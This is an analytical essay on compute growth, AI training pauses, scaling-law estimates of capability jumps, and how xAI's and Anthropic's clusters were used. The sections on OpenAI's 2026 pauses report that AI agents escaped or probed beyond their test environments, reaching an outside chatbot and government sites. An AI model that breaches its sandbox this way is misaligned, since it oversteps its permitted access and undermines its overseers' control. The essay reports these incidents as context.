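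Compute growth can also undermine a pause before it ends. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), two countries agree to stop improving their models when one is six months behind the other. If the lagging country secretly resumes work on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the level where the leader stopped. Catching up takes longer than six months because about 81% of the lagging country's progress had come from borrowing the leader's advances, and it has less left to borrow as the gap closes.

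Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret program that starts later progresses faster. The follower would need 8.6 months to catch up after a year of compliance, and 5.7 months after two years. The gap in ability hasn't changed, but the leader has much less time to discover the violation and respond.

To deter cheating in that shorter time, inspectors need a higher chance of finding a violation each month, which costs more. In Gan's main example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to the two countries once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens at month 18.9 of the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to month 31.8. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, that point comes at month 10.9.

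The exact dates depend on values that Gan chose for illustration, including how much each country cares about strategic control. But as long as compute grows and nothing else changes, a country that breaks the agreement later will catch up faster. A limit on new chips, or a chip shortage that lasted through the pause, would slow the catch-up. Gan's model may also overstate how quickly a country would catch up, because it leaves out the experience that teams lose by not doing large runs.

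### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. The Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that an AI agent in a supposedly closed test environment had found a gap in the network filters and contacted a public chatbot outside. ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for outside programmers kept running.

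OpenAI said it would resume training only once it had confidence in additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to "hit pause" again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

The eleven-day pause was far too short to show whether progress catches up. At 14 ECI points a year, eleven days of progress is 0.4 of a point, while chance alone can plausibly put a record-setting model six points above the trend. If OpenAI never made up the time, the pause would have shortened METR's time horizons by only about 4%. A halt would have to last about five months for the difference between catching up fully and resuming without catching up to reach six points.

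Little new hardware accumulated during the pause, either. If OpenAI's compute was still growing about fourfold a year, as it did in 2024 and 2025, the company had only about 4% more at the end of the pause than at the beginning. Other developers also kept working. After OpenAI's earlier slowdown in August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic thought its own safeguards prevented the behavior that might require such a pause. A company that pauses alone can learn from what its rivals release in the meantime, which makes catching up easier than after a worldwide halt.

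The episode does show that a frontier developer can stop and restart within two weeks, but also that restarting can mean losing progress. 北京商报 reports that OpenAI abandoned the training run involved in the incident and planned to begin a new one with more measures to keep the model on task. If the abandoned run had already taken a month, the total delay would be longer than the pause. Neither simple model accounts for this loss, because in both, developers keep everything they had when they stopped.

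OpenAI says the pause hurt its competitive position, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). This suggests the company didn't expect to recover the lost time immediately, but even a temporary delay can make a company lose customers.

The August slowdown may eventually be a better test of catch-up than the September pause. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it did smaller ones to check the models' behavior and its safeguards.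 In effect, it had capped the size of its own training runs. The eventual run would be a much better test if the hold lasted for many months while new chips kept arriving.

Outsiders may also be able to look for an effect more precisely. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a series of measurements, published by OpenAI in November 2026, of how well its models predict text. A long enough series could show whether later models returned to the earlier trend or stayed behind it. But the measurements are of base models, which have only been pretrained, so they would not show any progress that OpenAI lost or regained in reinforcement learning.

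## How much capability a sudden increase in compute buys

Even if a hardware shortage ends suddenly, capability will jump only if developers can quickly turn the new compute into much better models, which is the third premise of the argument for a jump. By a simple, rough calculation, a developer with ten times the compute it would have had on trend would probably gain the equivalent of five months to a year of ordinary progress, not counting any delays in putting the hardware to use.

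### The scaling law

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to the resources that went into it. The most important of these is training compute, which in pretraining depends on the size of the model and the amount of data:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

GPT-4 reportedly used 280 billion weights for each token and trained on 13 trillion tokens. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, an essay on OpenAI's models, puts these figures into the formula and gets about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

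The best-known scaling laws are about how badly a model predicts text. In simplified form:

prediction error = floor + A × (training compute)^(−α)

The floor is the error that no amount of compute can remove. Researchers estimate A and α from training runs. If α is 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error above the floor by 11%.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish a model's performance on a direct measure such as prediction error from its capabilities, the problems it can solve in the real world. They write that performance improves continuously, while capabilities may emerge abruptly and are harder to predict.

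Ho and colleagues relate compute directly to their capability score, an earlier version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65:

C = κ ln F + b

Here F is training compute, κ is how strongly capability responds to it, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of κ comes from comparing models within Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families. Each family has four models with the same training recipe, so the differences within a family come mostly from compute. The average κ was 0.168.

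Because the formula uses a logarithm, the gain in score depends only on the ratio between two amounts of compute. Going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP adds 0.168 × ln 10, or about 0.39, to the score. Going from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ also adds 0.39, though it takes a hundred times as much extra compute. The best models were gaining 0.55 a year, so the gain from a tenfold increase equalled about eight months of progress. Estimates of κ for the three families ranged from 0.12 to 0.20, which puts the gain between six and ten months.

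### From compute to months

On the usual trend, training compute grows by a factor g each year. Better algorithms and data have the same effect as multiplying compute by a further factor a. The capability score therefore rises by κ ln(g × a) a year. Now suppose a developer gets k times as much training compute as the trend would have supplied by that date, which adds an extra κ ln k. Dividing the extra gain by the yearly gain gives the size of the jump in time:

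months gained = 12 ln k ÷ ln(g × a)

κ cancels out. If training compute grows fivefold a year and better algorithms contribute another factor of three a year, having five times the expected compute equals about 7 months of progress, and having ten times equals about 10 months.

k measures a developer's compute relative to the trend, which is fivefold growth a year. If a developer opens a cluster five times larger than last year's, it is only keeping up with the trend, so k is 1 and the formula gives a gain of zero. For k to be 5, the new cluster would have to be 25 times larger than last year's. A developer's own trend can also differ from the industry's. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

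Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, still puts the growth of training compute at fivefold a year, with a range of four to six. The rate of algorithmic progress is much less certain. Ho and colleagues' central estimate was sixfold a year. In February 2026, an Epoch AI newsletter gave a best guess of about tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between 2 and 50. Its author added that the guess might change from day to day.

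With g at 5, the months gained are:

| Yearly gain from algorithms and data | Twice the expected compute | Five times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3.6 | 8.4 | 12.0 |
| 3× | 3.1 | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| 6× | 2.4 | 5.7 | 8.1 |
| 10× | 2.1 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| 50× | 1.5 | 3.5 | 5.0 |

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an even higher estimate, based on how quickly the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability falls. This estimate is probably too high for a developer at the frontier, because developers who are catching up can train on the outputs of better models and a frontier developer has no better model to copy.

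The range in the table is wide, but even ten times the expected compute gains a developer months rather than years. A model has to be about five months ahead of the ECI trend before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. With a tenfold yearly algorithmic gain, a developer would need about five times the expected compute to get that far ahead. Ordinary variation in chip supply provides much less. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over. If the whole doubling had come overnight and gone into training, it would have been worth two or three months of progress.

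The formula depends only on g × a, so its estimate changes little even if the best models haven't followed the fivefold trend. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) points out that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute. The models with the most compute were often not the best. If compute contributed less to the trend than people thought, algorithms and data must have contributed more. Ho and colleagues' yearly gain of 0.55 and their κ of 0.168 imply that effective compute grew about 26-fold a year, regardless of how much of that growth came from each source. At that rate, ten times the expected compute is worth 8.4 months.

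#### When the trend itself speeds up

When the trend is faster, the same increase in compute puts a model fewer months ahead of it. The model gains as many points as before, but ordinary progress would have produced that gain sooner.

This may already be happening at Anthropic, where METR estimates that the pace of progress has about doubled relative to March 2024 to October 2025, the baseline given in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. They tentatively attribute about 80% of the current speedup to AI assistance.

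If Anthropic's pace has doubled, every figure in the table would halve for Anthropic, and ten times the expected compute would be worth three and a half months instead of seven. I would not rely heavily on this if it were the only evidence.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

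Beyond chip shortages, uncertainty about algorithmic progress also makes it hard to predict whether AI could keep accelerating its own development with no new hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models this question and finds that it could in 49% of simulations. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would resolve 45% of the uncertainty, while knowing all the other inputs together would resolve 24%.

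### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference

The formula gives the size of the gain, but how soon it arrives depends on what the developer does with the new chips.

Pretraining a larger model is the slowest option. The run takes months, and the developer then has to post-train and test the model. If the run goes badly, some of that time is lost. But a better pretrained model tends to be better at almost everything, and reinforcement learning produces better results when it starts from one.

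Reinforcement learning is faster, because a developer can apply it to an existing model and may see results within weeks or months. At first, it also took little compute compared with pretraining. Until about September 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's analysis of GPT-5. Researchers then found reasoning methods that made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute.

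In Epoch AI's illustration for GPT-4.5, a developer spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. Tripling the post-training budget would add $4 million, or 2% of the total. If that helps as much as tripling the whole budget, the formula gives a gain of more than three months for almost no extra hardware. So developers didn't have to wait for a chip shortage to end before building the first reasoning models, because they could take the small amount of compute they needed from other uses.

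Reinforcement learning doesn't stay a small share of training compute for long. By one estimate, developers are increasing the compute they use for it tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1% of pretraining compute to 10% in four months and match pretraining in eight. Tripling it from there would double total training compute, so a shortage of chips would constrain developers more. A sudden delivery of hardware should therefore do more for reinforcement learning now than it would have done in 2024.

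Epoch AI expected in September 2025 that the rapid growth couldn't continue for much more than a year. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* made a similar guess and warned that progress could slow afterward. Progress hadn't visibly slowed by November 2026, when Epoch AI still estimated that the frontier was advancing by 14 ECI points a year.

More inference compute helps as soon as the new chips are running, because a provider can let an existing model work longer on each problem, or make several attempts and choose the best. Benchmark scores partly depend on how much inference compute the tester allows, as Ho and colleagues note, so even a capability index could rise without a new model.

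Two things limit how much capability extra inference compute buys. First, customers compete for the same chips. If a provider doubles its inference capacity while the number of requests rises by half, each request can have only a third more compute. Second, more effort can't always replace more ability. Tadepalli illustrates this with Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The standard economic model of research implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which is hard to believe. Likewise, many copies of a weak model, or one copy that thinks for a very long time, may never solve a problem that a stronger model solves easily.

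Better models can also make a given inference budget go further without new chips. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5. On Frontier-Bench, the model doubled the performance of its predecessor, Opus 4.8, at a lower cost per task. It also achieved similar performance with 26% fewer compute steps on average, so the same chips could do about 35% more work.

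### Memory and the size of models

The formula assumes that capability rises smoothly with compute. Arguably, new hardware could instead raise a limit on model size, because the memory in each group of tightly linked chips restricts how large a model developers can run at a reasonable speed.

Chips within a group exchange data much faster than chips in different groups. For Nvidia's H100, the usual group is a server of eight chips with 640 gigabytes of memory between them. For the B300, it is a rack of 72 chips with about 20 terabytes.

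To generate a token, the system has to read the model's weights from memory. If the model is too large for one group of chips, the provider can split its layers across several groups, and every token then has to pass through each group in turn. Suppose each group is a B300 rack, which takes about 36 milliseconds to read its whole memory. Suppose also that weights fill half of that memory and data from the conversations in progress fills the rest. Each pass then takes about 36 milliseconds for a model on one rack and about 90 for a model spread over four. Even if speculative decoding triples the output, users get about 83 tokens a second from the smaller model and 33 from the larger one.

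If each weight takes up half a byte, two H100 servers can run a model with about 1.3 trillion weights at a decent speed, and one B300 rack can run a model with about 20 trillion. A developer that could use 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for pretraining in 2024 would ideally have trained a model with around 4 trillion weights, so it had to choose between a smaller model and a slow, expensive one. The same limit applies to reinforcement learning, because the model has to generate huge numbers of attempts. Once the bigger racks arrive, developers can move to the size they wanted, and capability might jump. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is an obvious case to check because it is probably much larger than the company's earlier models.

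The mechanism is real, but there are two good reasons to doubt that it causes a large jump. First, providers can get around the limit by running a model across many groups of chips if they accept slower answers or higher costs, and DeepSeek designed a way to spread its V3 model over many servers. Second, racks arrive gradually, and a provider may need 12 to 18 months after a new system first appears in the cloud to install enough of them for a large user base.

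More memory also helps little once the model fits. A developer that spends about 10²⁷ FLOP on pretraining in 2026 would want a model with around 10 trillion weights, which one B300 rack can already hold. The developer could use more memory to make the model sparser, with more weights in total but a smaller share of them used for each token. Going from one weight in eight to one in thirty might double effective compute, which is equivalent to two or three months of progress by the formula.

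### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, nearly two years after GPT-4. It is a good test of the formula because OpenAI used about ten times as much pretraining compute as it did for GPT-4 but didn't train the model to reason at length.

Ho and colleagues' κ implies that ten times the compute should raise GPT-4's score from 1.60 to 1.99. GPT-4.5 scored 2.09, slightly better than compute alone would predict. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* reaches a similar conclusion by fitting a trend to the pretraining compute and benchmark results of eight Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion weights, that Meta released within eight months. GPT-4.5 landed on or above that trend.

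Yet GPT-4.5 disappointed many users, and the formula partly explains why. On the usual trend, training compute would have grown about 23-fold in the nearly two years between the models. It grew only tenfold, so k was about 0.4. With a tenfold yearly algorithmic gain, the formula puts GPT-4.5 two or three months behind schedule.

GPT-4.5's ECI score of 137 was about three months ahead of the trend for non-reasoning models but about six months behind the trend for reasoning models. Algorithmic progress should have added almost 0.6 to the score on Ho and colleagues' scale, but GPT-4.5 gained only about 0.1 beyond the effect of compute. Much of the field's progress in those two years came from reinforcement learning for reasoning, which GPT-4.5 lacked, so it missed those gains.

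GPT-4.5 was also very expensive to run. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model, lists prices of $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $15 for GPT-4o. OpenAI announced about six weeks after release that it would retire the model. Josh You of Epoch AI said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic, which was "a big disaster" from OpenAI's perspective.

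For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI applied its new reasoning methods to a smaller model rather than its biggest one. According to Epoch AI, using the biggest model would have taken too much time, too many experiments or more post-training data than OpenAI had. Running a large model through practice tasks is slow and costly, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. This is a clear case of a developer that had the compute but couldn't immediately combine it with the best methods.

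### Why new compute takes time to pay off

Some delay between getting a cluster and releasing a model is normal, and the models that make up the trend had it too. Only extra delay reduces the jump:

months ahead of trend = 12 ln k ÷ ln(g × a) − extra months of delay

This assumes that the developer can't add newer methods while it waits, so it is slightly pessimistic. If algorithmic progress is tenfold a year, ten times the expected compute equals seven months of progress. If the developer needs three extra months to get the cluster working, its lead shrinks to four months, which is too small to distinguish from chance on the ECI.

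Data is one likely cause of delay. Since ten times the compute calls for about three times the data, a developer that trained its last model on 160 trillion tokens would now want about 500 trillion. If it has only 200 trillion, it can repeat them a few times, but each repetition helps less. Reinforcement learning needs a different kind of data: tasks whose answers can be checked reliably, which developers have to design and test. They can do some of this work while they wait for chips, so a chip shortage might even leave them better prepared.

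Engineering problems are harder to solve in advance, because many appear only at full scale. GPT-4.5 needed more compute than OpenAI had in any one cluster, so the company trained it across several. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said that the company couldn't have trained it on GPT-4's software stack, and that the next tenfold increase would require fault tolerance. If each chip failed once in ten years, failures would interrupt a cluster of 100,000 chips about once an hour. Pilz and colleagues write that having a lot of compute "does not guarantee a powerful AI model".

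A developer also can't keep shortening training indefinitely by adding chips. Each update to the weights starts from the result of the previous one, so the updates must happen in sequence. More chips can process more data per update, but beyond some point this helps less and less. Developers have actually been making their runs longer, by a factor of about 1.4 a year according to Epoch AI. It also estimates that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense. A competitor that starts later, with better chips and methods, can overtake a very long run. Developers should reach that limit around 2027. If they then stop lengthening their runs and don't add chips any faster, training compute will grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold.

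Finally, some algorithms bring large gains only at scale, which could make a jump larger as well as later. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares modern transformers, the networks behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. For the same result, the transformer needed about a sixth as much compute as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and a twenty-sixth as much at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. At 2023 levels of compute, the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of the efficiency gains the study measured, on a logarithmic scale. Improvements that work equally well at every scale together raised efficiency by a factor of only 2.6.

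If that holds generally, some of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from using the same few algorithms with more compute, and a sudden increase in compute would bring some of that progress. If all algorithmic progress came from scale, the formula would become 12 ln k ÷ ln g, and ten times the expected compute would equal 17 months of progress instead of seven. That extreme case is unlikely because, according to Epoch AI's newsletter, models improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. The study's experiments also stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, five orders of magnitude below the scale to which it extends its results.

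Researchers still have to find out which methods work at the new scale. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". If a team puts all the ideas it saved up during a shortage into its first big run, one bad choice could spoil the model and waste months of compute. Testing the ideas one at a time spreads the gains over several models, and the biggest gain may come from the cluster's second or third large run.

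## What developers did with large new clusters

Extra compute makes the frontier jump only if the developer that gets it trains a stronger model with it, which is the fourth premise of the argument. xAI built the Colossus 1 data center in Memphis to train models. When Anthropic later rented all of it, by contrast, the first announced effect was that customers could use Anthropic's existing models more.

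### xAI's Colossus

xAI is Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX and also called SpaceXAI. To train its model Grok 3, it first tried to work with Oracle's cloud service, then decided that buying its own chips would be faster, according to Epoch AI. The first phase of Colossus, which xAI finished in 122 days, had over 100,000 H100s. Hardware for the second phase cost nearly $10 billion. By the end of 2025, Colossus 1 and a newer site, Colossus 2, together had about 550,000 H100-equivalents, and xAI was aiming for about 1.4 million at Colossus 2 alone.

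Grok 3 came out in February 2025 and was the first model in Epoch AI's data trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. At the usual sustained speed, 100,000 H100s perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three months. If training compute had grown fivefold a year from GPT-4's level, it would have reached 4 or 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by the time Grok 3 appeared, so building a cluster at record speed only brought xAI roughly level with the trend.

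Grok 3's score of 139 on the Epoch Capabilities Index fits this. Grok 3 was about five months ahead of the trend for non-reasoning models and six months behind the trend for reasoning models, close to GPT-4.5's position.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. According to TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier, posting record benchmark scores* (2025), it was the first model whose developer spent as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining. Epoch AI puts the total at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest training run it knows of. In a separate estimate, Epoch AI calculates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost about $490 million, but warns that xAI's public statements are often vague. The two estimates agree only loosely, since that many hours at the speed assumed for Grok 3 would give about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

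This time xAI did take a clear lead on at least one test. Grok 4 Heavy, a version of Grok 4 that runs several copies of the model on each question, scored 44.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. The runner-up scored 26.9%. Part of the lead came from inference compute, and the advantage in training compute was probably worth less than the score suggests. Epoch AI estimates the training compute of Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released two months earlier, at 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, though it labels the figure speculative. If both companies' methods were equally good and algorithms were improving tenfold a year, 3.3 times as much compute would put Grok 4 less than four months ahead.

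xAI managed these runs with less hardware than its rivals had. OpenAI had about 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, but it also had a very large number of users to serve. A developer with 200,000 chips that gives half of them to one training run can match a developer with 400,000 that gives it a quarter. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that xAI was still probably fifth a year later:

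| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Up to this point, xAI's behavior fit the fourth premise. It kept training large models in 2026, but the results have been slow to appear. In November 2025, Musk said that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion weights, twice as many as Grok 3 or Grok 4, and xAI planned to release it in the first quarter of 2026. In April, Musk said that Colossus 2 was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion weights and one with 10 trillion. Grok 5 still wasn't out in early December, according to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article on the Chinese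 news site 凤凰网.

In July, xAI released Grok 4.5, the first model it trained with the coding startup Cursor (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). Grok 4.6 followed in August. In November, someone asked Musk whether Grok 4.8 could beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Musk said no, but thought Grok 5 should, perhaps in two or three months.

### Anthropic's lease

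By the spring of 2026, Anthropic had more customers than it could serve. Its annualized revenue had risen from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion in April. Axios described "aggressive rate caps" and a shift to charging by usage, and TechInformed noted that growth had hurt reliability at peak hours.

On May 6 Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, which would give it more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 Nvidia GPUs within the month. The same day, according to its *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, it doubled the five-hour usage limits of its coding tool, Claude Code, on paid plans, stopped lowering those limits at peak hours for individual subscribers, and let outside programmers send more requests to its Opus models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on stage that the purpose of the deal was to raise subscribers'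 limits, as reported in Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026).

Musk was willing to lease Colossus 1 because xAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. The full rent of $3.75 billion a quarter must have helped too, since SpaceX's AI business had an operating loss of $2.469 billion in one quarter, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*.

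Anthropic seems to have paid a large premium to get the chips quickly. If the rent covered only Colossus 1's 300,000 H100-equivalents, Anthropic would be paying about $5.70 per H100-hour, compared with the roughly $2 that Epoch AI assumed when it estimated the cost of Grok 4. The deal also includes part of Colossus 2, so the real premium is smaller, but Epoch AI thinks it may still be large.

Despite its cost, the lease added only about a quarter to the compute Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. If Anthropic's compute was growing fourfold a year, that equals two months of growth. Even if the company had given training its usual share of the new chips, the formula gives a capability gain of about three weeks of progress.

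#### Customers and training compete for the same chips

A chip that serves customers starts earning money at once, whereas a chip used for training may contribute to a model that comes out in six months or never. Serving customers has also become much more profitable. In early 2025 Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. By the second quarter of 2026 it spent 48 cents, including compute for research and training.

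A shortage therefore leaves a company with a backlog of customers as well as ideas, and it has good reasons to serve the customers first, since they are ready to pay and can go to a competitor. This is a problem for the fourth premise because the developers with the best models tend to have the longest queues of customers. xAI could use its first big cluster for training partly because far fewer people were waiting to use its models.

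The lease may still have helped training, even though Anthropic raised customers' limits. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and has built software to distribute work among them. If Colossus 1 handles customers' requests, Anthropic can use some of its other chips for training, and outsiders wouldn't notice. The lease helped training if Anthropic would otherwise have taken chips away from it to serve customers. But if Anthropic would have kept rationing customers, all the new chips went to serving them.

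Anthropic's spending on compute rose 77% in the third quarter of 2026, to $9.9 billion, while its revenue rose 47%, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). If half of the second quarter's compute spending went on serving customers, and that half grew in line with revenue, then the other half, for research and training, roughly doubled.

The accounts are compatible with a big increase in training compute but don't establish one, because two other factors could explain the figures. About $5.0 billion of the quarter's spending was on short-term compute, which Anthropic says costs significantly more than its long-term contracts. Subscribers with higher limits can also use more compute without paying more, so the cost of serving them may have grown faster than revenue.

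Anthropic's next models didn't look like the product of a sudden jump either. The company's growth slowed in the third quarter after what Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls "a rough patch in terms of relative practical model quality". People disliked Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed them. Some of those Claude models were probably in training before Anthropic had the chips, so this isn't strong evidence against sudden jumps.

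Claude Opus 5.5 did much better, and Musk called it a masterpiece. By then Anthropic had been leasing Colossus 1 for about six months, long enough for the cluster to have contributed to the model. However, there is no visible link between the lease and any particular model. Anthropic had several other sources of new compute, and METR's researchers attribute most of the company's recent speedup to AI assistance with research rather than to faster growth in training compute.

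### Final runs, experiments and customers

Training a finished model takes a small part of a developer's compute. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about equally between serving customers and research and development (R&D), which includes training. In 2024, R&D had received more than half. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on serving customers, according to Epoch AI, so about 60% went to R&D.

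Most R&D compute goes to experiments. Epoch AI found that final training runs were a small share of R&D compute spending at all three companies it examined, OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. The final runs' share of FLOP would be somewhat larger, because experiments use chips less efficiently. During experiments, jobs fail, researchers stop to fix bugs, and chips sit idle between runs.

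These proportions matter more than they may seem to. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and gives 50 to customers, 40 to experiments and 10 to final training runs. (These are round numbers for illustration, not an estimate for any company.) It then gets 25 more units, which is about what Colossus 1 added for Anthropic. With algorithms improving tenfold a year, the formula gives very different results depending on what the developer does:

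| Use of the 25 new units | Compute for final runs | Gain in capability |
|---|---|---|
| All for customers | 10 | none |
| Same proportions as before | 12.5 | about 3 weeks |
| All for final runs | 35 | almost 4 months |

The developer could also reach 35 units without new chips by suspending 25 units' worth of experiments for a few months. This would slow its later progress, because it finds better methods through those experiments.

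Developers can also use new hardware for experiments, which contribute to frontier development without producing a jump. Lee (2025) points out in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that larger data centers let developers run more and larger experiments. The title refers to what a single data center could do in a month at the end of 2025. A team that could once run only one test at that scale can now compare twenty training recipes. These experiments lead to better algorithms over the following year or two, so their benefit would appear as a steeper trend rather than a sudden step.

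### What else a developer needs

xAI's experience in 2026 suggests that chips can be the easy part. Its engineers spent six to eight months rewriting the software for training, reinforcement learning and inference from scratch, according to 凤凰网. The company had built its first cluster in four. If the rewrite delayed the next frontier model by six months, xAI would need about seven times the expected compute just to cancel the delay. The real delay may have been shorter, since xAI went on releasing models in the meantime, and the new software should make later runs better. Anthropic had to build software for its mixture of chips too, and says that this took "years of significant investment", as reported by Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

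Skilled people are hard to add quickly. Engineers who had worked on SpaceX's Starlink satellites and Starship rocket joined xAI's rewrite, which an independent startup couldn't have arranged. xAI also got help from Cursor, which already specialized in coding tools.

A developer also needs a combination of model size, data and training methods that works at the new scale. xAI may have trained its seven models simultaneously partly to avoid relying on a single combination. But each model then gets, on average, a seventh of the chips, so the largest cluster doesn't automatically produce the largest run. Musk also plans to train Grok 5 on all the data SpaceX has produced in 25 years, hoping to make it the world's best AI engineer. That data might improve the model's engineering more than its other abilities.

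Financial risk also gives developers reason not to build an enormous cluster all at once, even if they could raise the money. Epoch AI argues that investors would rather scale up tenfold, see what the result earns and then decide whether to go further, because a thousandfold increase would be ruinous if returns were poor. This makes very large jumps in one developer's compute less likely, even if chips are plentiful.

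### Renting someone else's cluster

The developer best placed to use a cluster may not be the one that built it. In the spring of 2026, xAI had a finished data center, Colossus 1, that it no longer needed for training. Anthropic had paying customers, software that could run on the chips, and about $131 billion on hand by the middle of the year. It got Colossus 1 within weeks, while building a data center of that size would normally take a year or more.

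Anthropic made further deals with SpaceX between May and October, which together could be worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. The agreements cover about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs. Colossus 2 now supplies compute to Anthropic while also training Grok 5. Musk says his own model can't yet beat Anthropic's.

Leasing chips doesn't add to the world's supply, but it can increase the amount of compute at the frontier by moving chips from a weaker developer to a stronger one. A shortage makes such deals more attractive, because a developer with a mediocre model can earn more by renting out its chips than by using them. Records of chip ownership alone would not show this shift, since OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use.

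The compute can go back to xAI just as quickly. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that either company can end their original agreement on 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that the earliest exits from the two agreements between SpaceX and Anthropic are in April and May 2027. If SpaceX took back Colossus 1, xAI would regain 300,000 H100-equivalents, about half the compute it was using at the end of 2025, and Anthropic would have to find replacements or ration its customers' usage again.

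## Claude Mythos Preview and the cluster that preceded it

In October 2025, half a year before Anthropic leased Colossus 1, Amazon finished Project Rainier, a cluster it had built for Anthropic. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model well above the trend of its earlier ones. This looks more like the predicted jump than what followed the Colossus 1 lease. The timing suggests that the new chips caused the jump, but there are several other explanations, and the jump is much smaller by some measures than by others.

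### From Rainier to Mythos Preview

Amazon describes Rainier as a cluster of nearly half a million of its Trainium2 chips, spread over several data centers. It says the cluster has more than five times the compute Anthropic used to train its previous models, and it expected Claude to be using more than a million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025. Half a million Trainium2 chips have about as much compute as 330,000 H100s, which is a little over a quarter of what Anthropic was using that December.

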